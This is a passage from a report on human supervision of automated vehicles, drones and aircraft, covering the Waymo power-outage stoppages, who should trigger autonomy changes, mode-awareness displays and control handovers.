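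Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars were at some point in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which, under the regulator's definition, the car could not proceed without outside help. More than 96% of these stops ended when the car drove on by itself, and in the rest, staff or others had to move it. Waymo pointed out that the total also includes stops for heavy traffic and other ordinary reasons, so it probably overstates the number of cars waiting for an agent. But the 96% figure doesn't measure how long the stops lasted, and it would include a car that blocked a street for half an hour before driving away.

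*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents with driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stopped Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building. In seven incidents, cars blocked public transport. The agency thinks its records miss many cases because staff had more urgent work than writing reports, but admits that the effects of the cars are hard to separate from those of the power cut.

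Emergency dispatchers also had to wait. They made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders and spent more than two and a half hours on them in total, mostly on hold. One dispatcher stayed on the line for 53 minutes. Waymo later said at a city hearing that the surge in requests had delayed both the hotline and the answers to its cars, according to the county's transportation authority, SFCTA. A backup can fail at the same time as the main service if both depend on the same overloaded organisation.

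Most of the incident reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service. Suspending rides stops new trips, but cars already on the road still have to return, presumably past many of the same dark traffic lights.

The backlog may not explain every stopped car. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the power cut also knocked out mobile networks, and a car without a connection can't send a request for help or receive an answer. More agents would have shortened the queue but not helped those cars. Philip Koopman, an engineer who studies the safety of automated vehicles, told Fortune that the event was a failure of operational management rather than of the cars' software. This fits Waymo's account that the cars behaved as designed but the company could not answer their requests quickly enough.

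Outsiders cannot test the queueing model against that evening without knowing how many agents were on duty and how long each request waited. SFMTA has asked for the times and locations of the stops, but Waymo treats that information as confidential.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. Staff can also mark an area as having a power cut, so that the cars there ask less often. One decision by a person then replaces hundreds of separate confirmations. This will help less in an emergency that Waymo has not anticipated. The hotline had already failed in a smaller emergency on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls without an effective response, and Waymo addressed the problem only after the mayor sent a text message.

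## Who should decide when the level changes, the person or the machine?

Designers can let the system start a change of autonomy level (adaptive automation), leave the decision to the person (adaptable automation), or allow either to start one (mixed initiative). A similar choice arose during the San Francisco power cut, when Waymo's cars waited for a person to approve decisions that they could often have made correctly by themselves. Without the approvals there would have been no queue, but also no human check on whether it was safe to go.

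### Letting the machine decide

Operators are often least able to ask for help when they most need it. Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin (2019), in *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots*, give this as a reason for letting software take over from a struggling operator, who may be too preoccupied to hand over control. The operator may also be unreachable, for example when a drone loses its link and can't get permission to return home.

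An overloaded operator is harder to detect than a low battery or a lost link. *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles* (Ruff and Calhoun, 2013), a review of US Air Force experiments, lists several possible triggers for changing the autonomy level, including critical events, falling performance and signals from the operator's body. Vogl, Atchley and colleagues point out in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (2026) that bodily signals are noisy and differ between people. Even a correct estimate of overload doesn't show which task the system should take over, or for how long.

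Performance is easier to measure. In one experiment that Ruff and Calhoun describe, participants supervised simulated drones while software adjusted the autonomy level of an image-analysis task based on their performance on five types of task. They did better on the image task, and on some others, than when the level stayed constant. But the software raised the level more often than it lowered it, so people tended to stay at high levels, where complacency is more likely. A second version, in which the level was easier to lower, kept people at lower levels and still improved their speed and accuracy on the image task.

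The software may not have needed to measure performance. Ruff, Calhoun and colleagues (2013), in *Adaptive Automation for Multiple Aerial Vehicle Supervisory Control*, split 24 people into two groups. The autonomy level changed with each person's performance in one group and on a timer in the other. The groups' performance did not differ significantly. Perhaps any change of level helps because it stops people from settling into a routine. That would fit Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh's experiment, in which people caught more failures when the automation's reliability kept changing.

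However, a comparison of groups this small could easily miss a real difference, and the level changed more often in the performance group. Ruff and colleagues recommended a follow-up with matched pairs, in which one person's performance would trigger the changes and the other person would get the same changes at the same times.

Frequent changes can also cause mode errors. In other experiments in the Air Force review, participants assigned new jobs to drones and then replanned the drones' routes. They did better when both steps had similar autonomy levels than when one was highly automated and the other was not. Ruff and Calhoun took this as evidence that people were losing track of the current level. A system that automates one task to relieve a busy operator could therefore make the next task harder.

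### Letting the person decide

A person who starts a transition knows it has happened. In the pause-button example, the trouble began when the drone switched to RETURN and the operator didn't notice. That could not happen if only the operator could switch it. But the operator would then have to watch the battery, work out when to turn back, and remember to do it while busy with something else.

Kidwell, Calhoun and colleagues compared the two designs directly, again with simulated drones and an image-analysis task. According to Ruff and Calhoun, participants who set the autonomy level themselves did slightly better on a separate change-detection task but took slightly longer to analyze the images. Ruff and Calhoun suggest that choosing the level keeps people alert but takes some of their time. Both differences were small, so this comparison gives designers little reason to prefer either approach.

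Highly extraverted participants tended to choose the highest autonomy level, at which the system acted unless they vetoed it, while less extraverted participants chose a level that required their consent. In Rebensky and colleagues' surveillance study, people left more wrong labels uncorrected at the veto level than at any other. Some operators may therefore choose a level at which they miss more of the machine's mistakes.

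*Evaluating Variable Autonomy for a Teleoperated Navigation Task in a Habituated Environment* (2025) found a clearer trade-off. Participants guided a robot through a simulated office while doing a second task. Either they or the robot decided when to switch between manual driving and remote monitoring. When the robot decided, the work was more efficient and participants had a lower workload, but they also had lower situation awareness. Participants rated their own awareness, and people who make the switching decisions may feel better informed than they are.

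Designers can make the person's decision easier by signalling when to make it. Ruan, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *An Exploratory Study on Human-Robot Interaction using Semantics-based Situational Awareness*, analysed results from 14 people who searched a simulated disaster site with a robot. Only the operator could switch between autonomous and manual driving. In one of two trials, the screen showed scores for signs of human activity, radiation and sensor noise, and a sound played when a score rose. In that trial, people switched sooner when the situation changed and rated their workload lower. The researchers had advised them to take manual control in such situations, so much of the benefit may have come from the sound, which signalled when to do so.

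### The US Army experiment

Vogl and colleagues tested whether it matters if the person agrees to a transition, in an experiment that the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory reported in November 2025. Twenty-four Army aviators, with an average of about 2,600 flight hours, each did four tasks at once in a desktop simulation: putting out warning lights, retuning a radio on instruction, keeping a drifting circle on a target, and pumping fuel to keep two tanks at the right level.

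The system could take over any of these tasks, and did each about as well as a novice or slightly better. It decided when to take over based on an estimate of the pilot's workload. To avoid the problem of noisy bodily signals, Vogl and colleagues calculated a workload score in advance for each of 192 combinations of task demands. During the simulation, the software looked up the score for the current combination. If the score was too high, the software picked the task whose automation would help most, and if the score was too low, it picked a task to give back.

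In the voluntary condition, the software suggested a change by turning an on-screen switch red or green, and the pilot decided whether to make it. In the forced condition, the software made the change itself, and the pilot could not refuse or reverse it. Vogl and colleagues also varied the display. The fuller version had a panel showing the workload estimate and the thresholds for a change, and it let pilots adjust some of the system's decision-making. The sparse version had only the switches.

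Each pilot completed four ten-minute blocks, one for each combination of transition and display, in an order that varied between pilots. The simulation froze from time to time so that pilots could answer questions about the situation. The table gives the average scores, with higher numbers better in every row. (The original lists the last three measures as negative numbers, because it uses them as signs of workload.)

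| Measure | Sparse display, forced | Sparse display, voluntary | Fuller display, forced | Fuller display, voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Perception | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Projection | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Multitasking efficiency | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Warning lights | 63.8 | 66.6 | 67.6 | 67.3 |
| Radio | 47.7 | 61.7 | 40.8 | 76.7 |

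Vogl and colleagues concluded that voluntary transitions preserve comprehension and trust, and that the fuller display adds to workload and harms situation awareness. They recommended that Army aircraft use voluntary transitions and sparse displays by default, with forced transitions only in emergencies.

### Do voluntary transitions help?

Comprehension scores were much higher with voluntary transitions for both displays. However, one of the questions was about which tasks the system had automated in the previous period. Pilots who made the changes themselves could answer this much more easily. The result is still useful, because knowing what the system is doing is part of mode awareness, but it doesn't show that these pilots understood the rest of the situation better.

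Pilots scored somewhat lower on perception with voluntary transitions. Perception covers simple facts such as which warning lights were on, and pilots may have missed some of these while considering the software's suggestions. Critics of voluntary transitions expect this kind of distraction, but the experiment did not test whether it caused the lower scores.

The radio scores are better evidence for voluntary transitions because they measure work rather than memory. They were 14 points higher with the sparse display and 36 points higher with the fuller one. Pilots may have handled the radio better themselves or been good at choosing when to hand it over.

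The evidence on trust is weaker. Pilots' answers to a trust questionnaire did not differ reliably between conditions. Vogl and colleagues relied more on eye tracking, and treated less time spent looking at an automated task as a sign of trust. With voluntary transitions, pilots looked less at the fuel task while it was automated, but the difference was not statistically significant for the other three tasks. The automation was designed to score only about 80% on most tasks, so a pilot who stops checking it may be complacent.

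The forced condition gave pilots less control than most real designs do. The Army pilots had to accept every change, whereas a survey pilot can usually cancel a drone's automatic return home. The experiment therefore didn't compare voluntary transitions with automatic ones that the pilot can undo.

### Did the fuller display do harm?

Vogl and colleagues write that the sparse display led to better projection, but pilots' average projection scores were higher with the fuller display (0.72 and 0.54) than with the sparse one (0.21 and 0.36).

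The same seems to have happened with multitasking, the main evidence that the fuller display increased workload. Vogl and colleagues reversed the sign of every score on which a higher number meant better performance, so that higher would always mean more workload. Multitasking efficiency then became −0.76 and −0.83 with the fuller display, and −0.62 and −0.64 with the sparse one. Under this coding, the fuller display's lower numbers mean less workload. The warning-light scores, the other significant difference between the displays in the workload analysis, also indicate less workload with the fuller display.

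A significant result in these tests shows that the two displays differed, but readers need the averages to tell which was better. Before the main tests, Vogl and colleagues also combined their measures using a statistical method that can give a combined score either sign, so someone has to check each score against the original measures. An unnoticed sign reversal could explain the contradiction. Swapped columns in a table could also explain it, and in that case the written conclusions might be right.

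Some results don't depend on the coding. Pilots' ratings of their workload were nearly the same in all four conditions, between 59.9 and 62.2 out of 100. Comprehension was better with the sparse display, though mostly when transitions were forced. The projection questions may have little to do with the automation, since one of them asked how many seconds remained until the next prompt to rate workload.

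Until someone resolves the contradiction, designers should not rely on the advice to use sparse displays. *Teaming with Technology*, a review of adaptive automation, instead associates healthier trust with changes that the system makes visible and that people can quickly override. Vogl and colleagues also suggest showing the extra information on demand. However, in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues found that letting operators choose how much they saw did not make their use of automation more accurate than a fixed setting.

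### When both can switch

Mixed initiative is meant to combine the two designs by letting the person decide when they can and having the machine step in when they can't. But the two may disagree. In *A Hierarchical Variable Autonomy Mixed-Initiative Framework for Human-Robot Teaming in Mobile Robotics*, Panagopoulos, Petousakis and colleagues (2022) call this a *conflict for control*, in which the operator and the software repeatedly override each other.

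Chiou and colleagues came across such conflicts with a robot that had two autonomy levels. The operator could drive it with a joypad, or click on a destination and let it drive there by itself. Software could also switch between the levels. It continually compared the robot's speed towards its destination with the speed that an ideal route planner would suggest, and smoothed the shortfall so that brief dips would not matter:

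new average = 0.06 × latest shortfall + 0.94 × previous average

The first version switched levels whenever this average passed 0.07 metres a second. Suppose an operator who has been driving well stops the robot to read a hazard sign. The shortfall jumps to its maximum of 0.1 metres a second, and the average passes the limit after 20 readings. The robot then drives off by itself before the operator has finished reading the sign.

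This version switched autonomy levels far too often in a pilot test. The final version replaced the single limit with overlapping ranges for small, medium and large shortfalls. It also never switched while the robot was reversing, since an operator who is reversing is probably trying to get out of trouble. But it still could not distinguish an operator who had stopped on purpose from one who was stuck.

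Chiou and colleagues ran two experiments on this question. In the first, 16 people drove a simulated robot through a maze-like arena, with sensor noise to hinder the robot and puzzles to distract the operator. In the second, 12 people used a real robot to search offices for hazard signs and stuffed animals that represented victims.

| Experiment | Who could switch levels | Completion time | Workload score | Switches per trial |
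|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Operator only | 418.5 s | 43.6 | 10.4 |
| Simulation | Software only | 392.3 s | 28.9 | 3.1 |
| Simulation | Either | 374.2 s | 33.2 | 13.6 (1.3 by software) |
| Real robot | Nobody (manual driving) | 366.3 s | 38.9 | None |
| Real robot | Operator only | 327.9 s | 25.9 | 9.1 |
| Real robot | Either | 349.5 s | 29.9 | 15.1 (3.4 by software) |

In the simulation, mixed initiative was fastest, and people found the work easiest when they did not have to think about switching. But the same people had produced the operator-only results seven months earlier, so practice may explain part of the improvement.

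With the real robot, each person tried all three arrangements in a varying order, and the advantage of mixed initiative disappeared. Operators were significantly faster when they alone controlled the switching than when they drove manually. With mixed initiative, they were neither significantly faster than with manual driving nor significantly slower than when they switched alone.

Chiou and colleagues blamed conflicts for control between the operators and the software. Some operators moved closer to a sign to read it, or struggled through a doorway narrowed by a box, and the software classed this as poor driving and switched the robot to autonomy. The number of switches fits this explanation. With mixed initiative, where both could switch, the operators made about 11.7 switches each, 2.6 more than when only they could switch, and the software made 3.4. Most of the operators' extra switches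 may have reversed the software's.

Trials in which the software switched the autonomy level more often also took longer. The conflicts may have wasted time, but slow or exploratory driving would also have triggered more switches.

One way to prevent a conflict over control is to decide in advance whether the person or the machine has priority. With ArduPilot's battery failsafe, a pilot who cancels the automatic return regains control without conflict but usually loses the failsafe's protection. Another method, which Panagopoulos and colleagues cite from earlier work, requires the person or the machine to agree to any switch the other proposes. This also prevents conflict, but the machine can't take over when the operator is unreachable.

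Panagopoulos and colleagues gave Chiou's software more information about the operator. One program used a webcam to estimate from the position of the operator's head whether they were looking at the screen, and a second estimated where they were trying to go. If the operator was exploring a place of interest by hand, the software left them in control. If they looked away while the robot was moving under manual control, the software switched to autonomy. If the robot was already driving itself when they looked away, the software kept it in autonomy.

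Thirteen people tried both versions on a simulated disaster site. They averaged 0.23 collisions per trial with the new version, compared with 1.23 with the old one. Ten people had no collisions with the new version, while five had none with the old one. Panagopoulos and colleagues also reported fewer conflicts with the new version, which they counted from the experimenters' notes and participants' remarks. Completion times did not differ significantly.

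The improvement depended partly on having a map of interesting places at the site in advance, which helped the software recognise when someone was exploring. A rescue robot might not have such a map. An operator can also look at the screen while thinking about something else, and the webcam would still count them as available.

### Delegating by named plays

Asking for consent becomes impractical as a fleet grows. The Army pilots each managed one simulation, but an operator who had to approve every change of level on ten drones would have another queue of requests. *Delegation* lets the operator make some of these decisions earlier, when there is time to think. The operator gives the system a task as a supervisor would brief a capable subordinate, with as much or as little detail as the situation needs.

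In one form of delegation, the operator calls a *play*, a named package of actions. A survey pilot might use a play called "survey north field" to tell the drone to photograph the field, avoid the road, turn back at a chosen battery level, and hover and ask for instructions if someone is standing at the landing spot. The drone would later switch to Return automatically, but the pilot would have already made that decision and could expect the switch.

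Ruff and Calhoun describe a prototype called FLEX-IT that let drone pilots move between several levels of control. At the lowest level, they flew by hand with throttle and stick. At the highest, they called a play with a spoken command, and the system began planning the play's tasks. The pilots could change the details, take control and give it back.

There was also an intermediate level that the developers called the "noodle", after a flexible line that extended from the drone's nose on the map. The pilot bent the line with the stick and throttle to draw the drone's next path. Drawing typically took less than a minute. Ruff and Calhoun compared this time with an estimate of how long the paths would take to fly, and suggested that the noodle could save 90% of the pilot's attention time. But this assumes that the pilot can ignore the drone while it flies the path, and someone still has to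 notice if it meets an obstacle.

Nineteen drone operators who saw storyboards and a demonstration of FLEX-IT thought that it was promising and that moving between levels seemed natural. In later 90-minute sessions, pilots and video-game players used an expanded version for several drones, and their comments showed that it still needed to be more flexible and easier to use. These opinions about a prototype don't show whether plays reduce mode errors. De Visser, Kidwell and colleagues worked on combining delegation with adaptive automation for drones in *Best of Both Worlds Design and Evaluation of an Adaptive Delegation Interface*.

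Plays seem most useful for events the operator can foresee, such as a low battery. The operator still needs to be able to interrupt a play, and needs a rule for what happens to the rest of it afterwards. If the survey pilot takes over to avoid a bird, the system should presumably keep the low-battery instruction but drop the instruction to follow the route.

The operator also has to know what a play contains. The Watchkeeper's master override was in effect a named package of instructions, and the crews who selected it did not know that it could also affect touchdown detection.

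## How should a display announce the current level and a coming change?

The supervisor has to know when the autonomy level has changed, whoever decided on the change. Most systems display the current mode as a word, an abbreviation or a symbol. Airliners have done so for decades, but experiments with their pilots show that a label on a screen is not enough to ensure that they notice a change.

### Pilots who looked at the wrong mode and did nothing

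Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens published the best-known experiment in 2007. Mumaw had outlined its design in *What's it doing now* (2000), when the analysis was just beginning. The participants were ten captains and ten first officers from two US airlines who flew only the Boeing 747-400 at work. Each flew a simulator of that aircraft from San Francisco to Los Angeles for about an hour, with an experimenter as the second pilot. An eye tracker recorded where the participants looked.

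Instructions from air traffic control made the pilots change modes and recover ones they had lost. Three times, the researchers also replaced a mode label with one that was wrong for that stage of the flight and left it there for several minutes. *Analysis of Pilot Monitoring Skills and a Review of Training Effectiveness* (Mumaw, Billman and Feary, 2020) gives the detection figures below. It cites a report from 2000, but the details match the 2007 experiment.

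| Event | Result |
|---|---|
| Three wrong labels, 20 pilots | 11, 10 and 10 pilots looked at them |
| The 31 occasions when a pilot looked at a wrong label | A pilot pointed out the error once |
| A cruise mode that would not start the planned descent | 4 pilots corrected it in time, and 9 looked at it but left it on |
| Mode changes that pilots made themselves | No look at the label within 20 seconds in 34% of cases |
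| Automatic changes that pilots could expect | No look in 31% |
| Automatic changes that were less expected | No look in 40% |

Some pilots never looked at the label, and a brighter one might have helped them. Others looked at it but did not act on it. Mumaw and Billman report in *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness* that many of the pilots whose aircraft stayed at cruising altitude were surprised and could not explain why it had stayed there. A more noticeable label would probably not have helped these pilots, because they did not understand the abbreviation on it.

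The 34% figure also somewhat weakens the case for voluntary transitions, because these pilots often did not check whether the aircraft had done what they asked.

The wrong labels were a slightly unfair test because they seem to have changed only the display. A pilot who saw the aircraft flying normally had some reason to ignore them or blame the simulator. The cruise mode result is more convincing because that mode was real. Mumaw and colleagues themselves point out that eye trackers may be less precise than researchers assume when the target is as small as a mode label.

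The mode label seldom changes, which gives pilots a sensible reason to neglect it. Mumaw and colleagues describe models in which an instrument's rate of change is one of the best predictors of where people look. During automated approaches, the 747 pilots spent about 2% of their time looking at the mode label and 14% looking at the instrument that shows the aircraft's attitude. But in another simulator study, crews breaking off a landing spent 16% of their time looking at the mode label, presumably because they knew that the maneuver changes several modes at once.

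In *A Second Interview Excerpt*, an airline pilot admits, "I don't always look." He sometimes forgets that his heading mode rules out the kind of climb he has selected, and half a minute later he wonders why the aircraft is still level. Then he reads the mode label and sees his mistake. The label helps him diagnose the problem, but he notices it from the aircraft's behaviour, as the crews that Woods and Sarter studied usually did.

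### One label for two modes

A label can also mislead a crew even when it is easy to see and matches what they expect. Turkish Airlines flight 1951, a Boeing 737, crashed short of the runway at Amsterdam in 2009. Dekker (2023) explains that the 737 displayed RETARD for two modes of its automatic throttle, both of which reduce the engines to idle. One is used for a descent and then switches to a mode that protects against flying too slowly. The other is used for touchdown and provides no such protection, since an aircraft that has landed doesn't need it.

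A faulty altimeter read minus 7 feet while the aircraft was still high on its approach, so the automatic throttle went into its touchdown mode, which the display showed as RETARD. The autopilot used a different altimeter and kept flying the approach. The crew wanted to slow down and descend, so RETARD matched what they expected to see, and for 70 seconds the aircraft did what they wanted.

After that, they would have had to notice that the speed was still falling and that the label had not changed. A signal at every mode change would not have helped, because the expected change never came. Different words for the two modes would have been better, because a crew who read "TOUCHDOWN" in mid-air would at least have known that something was wrong. However, Dekker points out that the manuals and training never explained which altimeter the throttle used.

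### What designers have tried

Dönmez Özkan, Mirnig and colleagues (2021), in *Mode Awareness Interfaces in Automated Vehicles, Robotics, and Aviation*, reviewed 103 papers published since 2011. They counted 25 that used eye-catching elements such as flashing or colour changes, 23 that combined vision with another sense, 21 that used words and 19 that used symbols. Some designers moved the mode label closer to the controls or projected it on the windscreen, and others simplified the rest of the display.

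The review found no agreed names for modes. Cars have "assist" and "auto", while robots have "supervised", "supervisory" and "inspection". It also found that many indicators were designed for simpler automation and show too little, but that adding more to an already full cockpit or dashboard can make people less aware of the mode.

Researchers have tested few of these designs conclusively. Almost all the studies took place in simulators or laboratories. Dönmez Özkan and colleagues found only one long-term study of ordinary use, which followed Tesla drivers for six months, and no direct measure of mode awareness. Researchers instead used general questionnaires about situation awareness or usability, or recorded whether people looked at the indicator. Looking at the indicator is a poor substitute for understanding it, as the 747 pilots show.

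### Showing who controls what

The name of a mode is useful only to someone who remembers what it stands for. A display could instead show how the work is divided. For the survey drone, this is what happens in three hand-flown modes when the pilot lets go of the sticks:

| Mode | Who keeps the height? | Who corrects for wind? |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Drone | Drone |
| Altitude | Drone | Pilot |
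| Stabilized | Pilot | Pilot |

If the drone drops from Position mode to Altitude mode, one cell changes, and the display can highlight it. The pilot then learns that they must now correct for wind, without recalling the difference between two similar names. On flight 1951, a display like this would have needed separate entries for the autopilot and the throttle, because the autopilot was flying an approach while the throttle was in a landing mode.

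The controls can show the same information. In the pause-button example, the operator knew that the drone was in RETURN but had forgotten that the button would resume the mission. If the button's label changed from "Hover" to "Resume mission", the operator would see what the button does when about to press it. This works on a touchscreen, but it doesn't help an operator who presses a familiar spot without reading the label.

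Giving every mode its own colour is less practical, because modern airliners have about 20 modes and nobody can tell 20 colours apart at a glance. A designer could use colour only for the autonomy level, such as one background colour whenever the person has to steer, and use words for the modes within each level. Colours have different associations in different cultures, as Dönmez Özkan and colleagues note, so a word or shape should always accompany them.

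### Sound, vibration and light

An operator who is looking elsewhere can still hear or feel a signal. *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* recommends spreading signals across the senses so that they do not mask each other, and making each important signal distinct from all others. The advice comes from a review of 120 articles and feedback from 21 practitioners who used it to assess designs. Neither the review nor the feedback tested whether the advice helped operators notice more mode changes.

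Car designers have tried the widest range of signals. The papers that Dönmez Özkan and colleagues reviewed cover vibrating seats and steering wheels, coloured lights, slight tilting of the car, and even scents. The results were mixed. In one study, a sound and a dashboard symbol together were not enough to convey the mode. In another, vibration through the steering wheel made drivers respond worse. Pilots rejected sound as the main channel, partly because cockpits are noisy. The review gives no effect sizes for these findings, so it cannot show which signal works best or by how much.

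On Flight 1951, vibration warned the crew about their speed but could not show them that the throttle was still under automatic control. When the aircraft was close to stalling, at just over 400 feet, motors shook both control columns. Within three seconds, one pilot had called out the speed and another had pushed the thrust levers forward. But the automatic throttle then pulled the levers back to idle.

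Even a loud and specific alarm can fail. Mumaw and Billman describe crashes in which disoriented pilots kept pushing the nose down while a recorded voice repeated "terrain", in some cases for up to ten seconds.

Alarms also lose their value when they sound for the wrong reason. Earlier in flight 1951, the faulty altimeter had set off a horn that warns of a landing with the wheels up. The warning made no sense to the crew because the aircraft was thousands of feet above the ground, and nothing in their manuals linked the horn to the throttle. The horn stopped once they lowered the wheels.

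A sudden alarm may startle an operator into grabbing the controls before checking which mode is in force, so it makes sense to keep the harshest sounds for changes that need immediate action and to announce routine ones quietly. Signals can also become frequent. An operator with ten drones, each needing help every 20 minutes, gets a request every two minutes on average. Adding an advance notice for each request raises that to one signal every minute.

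### Announcing a change before it happens

One clear advantage of advance notice over a signal at the change itself is that it gives people a reason to look. The crews who broke off their landings probably expected the modes to change, and they watched the mode label about eight times as much as the 747 pilots did during an approach. A review that Zhang and colleagues cite also linked longer warnings to better takeovers by car drivers.

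A countdown is possible only if the system can predict the change. If the survey drone is flying at 5 metres a second towards a geofence 60 metres away, the display can count down from 12 seconds. The system can predict a low-battery return several minutes ahead, though a headwind can suddenly shorten the estimate. The link can fail without warning, but the display could still show in advance what the drone will do if that happens, which overlaps with displays of the system's plans.

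The countdown should also make clear what happens at zero. "Return in 12 seconds" could mean that the drone will fly home by itself or that the pilot has 12 seconds to bring it home. A pilot who guesses wrong will do nothing when they should act, or the reverse.

A display is more likely to be wrong when it predicts a change than when it reports one that has already happened. Suppose the drone needs its pilot to take over on 10 flights out of 1,000. A warning system catches 95% of these cases and gives a false warning on 5% of the other flights. It will produce about 9.5 correct warnings and 49.5 false ones, so about five out of six warnings are false even though the system sounds accurate. Warning earlier usually increases the share of false warnings, because the system has less information. After a season of such warnings, a pilot could reasonably start to ignore them.

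### Asking the person to confirm

Airlines already ask pilots to confirm mode changes by having one pilot read the new mode aloud from the display, so that both know it. Mumaw and colleagues summarise a 2006 experiment in which Björklund and colleagues checked how well this works. Six crews each flew a 737 simulator twice from Amsterdam to London. The pilots called out 146 of the 521 mode changes, or 28%.

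The pilot who spoke had looked at the label first in only 32 of the 146 callouts. In the other 114, the pilot probably called out the mode they had just selected or were expecting. The second pilot then learns what the first one believes, which has some value, but the callout does not confirm that the aircraft is in that mode. In 40% of the 418 changes with usable eye-tracking data, neither pilot looked at the label within 20 seconds.

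Six crews is a small sample, but a button marked "OK" would probably have the same weakness, because a busy operator can press it without reading the message. A confirmation that depends on the message's content would be harder to give without reading. The drone's display could, for example, ask the pilot to choose between "I have the height" and "The drone has the height". This takes a second or two longer, which is acceptable for a planned handover but much too slow for an emergency. A forced transition cannot wait for an answer anyway, so its confirmation can only show whether the operator has noticed the change.

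### Matching the controls before the transfer

At Nogales and in the T150 accident, the danger came from the position of a lever at the moment of transfer, which a label naming the new mode would not have shown. Suppose the survey drone needs half throttle to hover and the pilot switches to a hand-flown mode with the throttle at zero. Without thrust, the drone falls about five metres in the first second and 20 metres in two, so a pilot flying it at a height of 20 metres would have almost no time to realise what was wrong.

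The simplest remedy is to display both settings before the switch, such as "drone 50%, stick 0%". At Nogales, the display could have shown that the engine was running and that the second console's lever was in the position that would stop it. But the pilot was in a hurry and skipped his checklist, so he might not have read the display either.

A stricter design blocks the transfer until the settings match. This would prevent the error, but it would also delay a pilot who has to take over immediately, perhaps because the drone is flying towards someone. A designer might therefore block the transfer only when the mismatch is dangerous, such as a lever position that would stop the engine in flight.

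Alternatively, the drone can keep its own throttle setting until the stick reaches it. If that setting is 50%, the pilot switches to manual with the stick at zero, pushes it up, and gains control as it passes 50%. This avoids a sudden drop, but the stick does nothing for the first half of its travel. When the *Manawanui* didn't respond to its thruster controls, the crew concluded that the controls had failed. A drone pilot could make the same mistake unless the display showed that the stick had not yet reached the drone's throttle setting.

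In the 737, motors move the thrust levers as the automatic throttle changes the power, so their position matches the engine power when a pilot takes over. The crew can also see and feel the levers move, though on flight 1951 the levers at idle, like the label, fitted what the crew expected. While the automatic throttle stays on, it can move the levers back after a pilot has moved them.

### Transferring control gradually

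Control can also pass from the system to the person over several seconds. In the simplest form of shared control, the vehicle combines both inputs:

command = person's share × person's input + system's share × system's input

The person's and the system's shares of the steering add up to one, and the person's share rises from zero to one during the transfer. A clumsy first input from the person doesn't cause a jump, because the system is still doing most of the steering.

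The method works well only while the driver and the system agree. If an obstacle is straight ahead, the driver might steer 10 degrees to the left halfway through the transfer while the system steers 10 degrees to the right. Either command alone would have avoided the obstacle, but the combined command is zero, so the car drives into it.

The effect of the controls also changes throughout the transfer. A 10-degree steering input turns the wheels by 2 degrees when the driver's share is 20%, and by 8 degrees when it is 80%. A driver who turns the steering wheel further because the car seems sluggish may overshoot as their share grows. The display would have to show the current share while the driver should be watching the road.

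The right duration for a transfer is also hard to choose. Drivers in Merat and colleagues' study needed 35 to 40 seconds to settle in their lane. A transfer of two or three seconds would end long before that, but one that lasted the full time would leave control divided for more than half a minute.

A designer could hand over one function at a time, such as speed first and steering later, which would make each step easier to display. But each step is a partial change, and the pilots Sarter and Woods studied found partial changes hard to follow. This approach would therefore suit a planned handover, with time to announce every step, better than a sudden one.

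### Supervising a fleet and flying one drone: FleetScape

*FleetScape* combines several of these ideas in a display for building inspection. The supervisor wears a headset and sees a three-dimensional miniature of the site, with the drones moving around it. A flat map and a status board are beside it. The supervisor can let a drone inspect by itself, draw it a new route, or fly it by hand.

When the supervisor takes manual control, the drone's marker turns yellow on the miniature and the map, and the word "Manual" appears on the status board and the control panel. The supervisor can control only one drone manually at a time, and the others continue by themselves. An early version rotated the whole view to follow the chosen drone. Pilots complained that they lost track of the rest of the fleet, so the designers replaced the rotation with a gentler zoom.

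Six experienced drone pilots, five of them licensed, took part in the main study. Each supervised simulated fleets of 5, 10 and 15 drones, in varying order, in seven-minute sessions. The drones had to cover 532 points on five buildings, and some lost satellite positioning on the way. The simulation paused three times per session for questions about the situation.

| Average result | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
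|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness of mission progress (0 to 1) | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Awareness of the drones' status (0 to 1) | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Workload (1 to 10) | 4.2 | 5.8 | 6.3 |
| Points covered per drone | 39.6 | 38.2 | 32.1 |

Awareness of individual drones fell sharply between 5 and 10 drones, while awareness of the overall mission held up fairly well. Output per drone may have been lower at 15 drones because there was little left for them to do. At 32.1 points each, they covered about 480 of the 532 points.

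The study compared fleet sizes, and every pilot used the same display, FleetScape, so it cannot show that FleetScape is better than an ordinary screen or that the yellow markers made any difference. The claim that FleetScape clarifies transitions is based on what pilots said and how they used the display. They liked zooming from the fleet to one drone, but found moving drones hard to select in crowded areas and went back to the status board.

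The study did not measure mode errors. Its closest measure was a question about how many drones had stopped their automation and why. Reasons included lost positioning, a near collision, landing and manual control. Scores for the reasons fell from 0.88 with 5 drones to 0.56 with 10 and 0.59 with 15. A pilot could answer wrongly without ever giving a drone the wrong command, or answer correctly and still give one.

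One transition in FleetScape deserves such a test. When a drone finishes a route the supervisor drew, it automatically goes back to inspecting the nearest surface. The display shows the drone's progress along the route only while the supervisor has that drone selected. The system has sounds for warnings, completed surfaces, returns and landings, but the paper mentions none for this change, so a supervisor who is busy with another drone could easily miss it.

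## Does it help to show why the system acts and what it will do next?

A supervisor who notices that a drone has changed mode still has to decide whether to let it continue. When the survey drone turns for home halfway across a field, the right response depends on why it turned and whether it will get there. *Transparency* is the extent to which a display shows the system's state, reasons, plans and uncertainty. In several experiments, more transparency helped people accept good advice from a machine but did little to help them catch bad advice. Few experiments have tested whether transparency helps people handle a change of autonomy level.

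### Three levels of transparency

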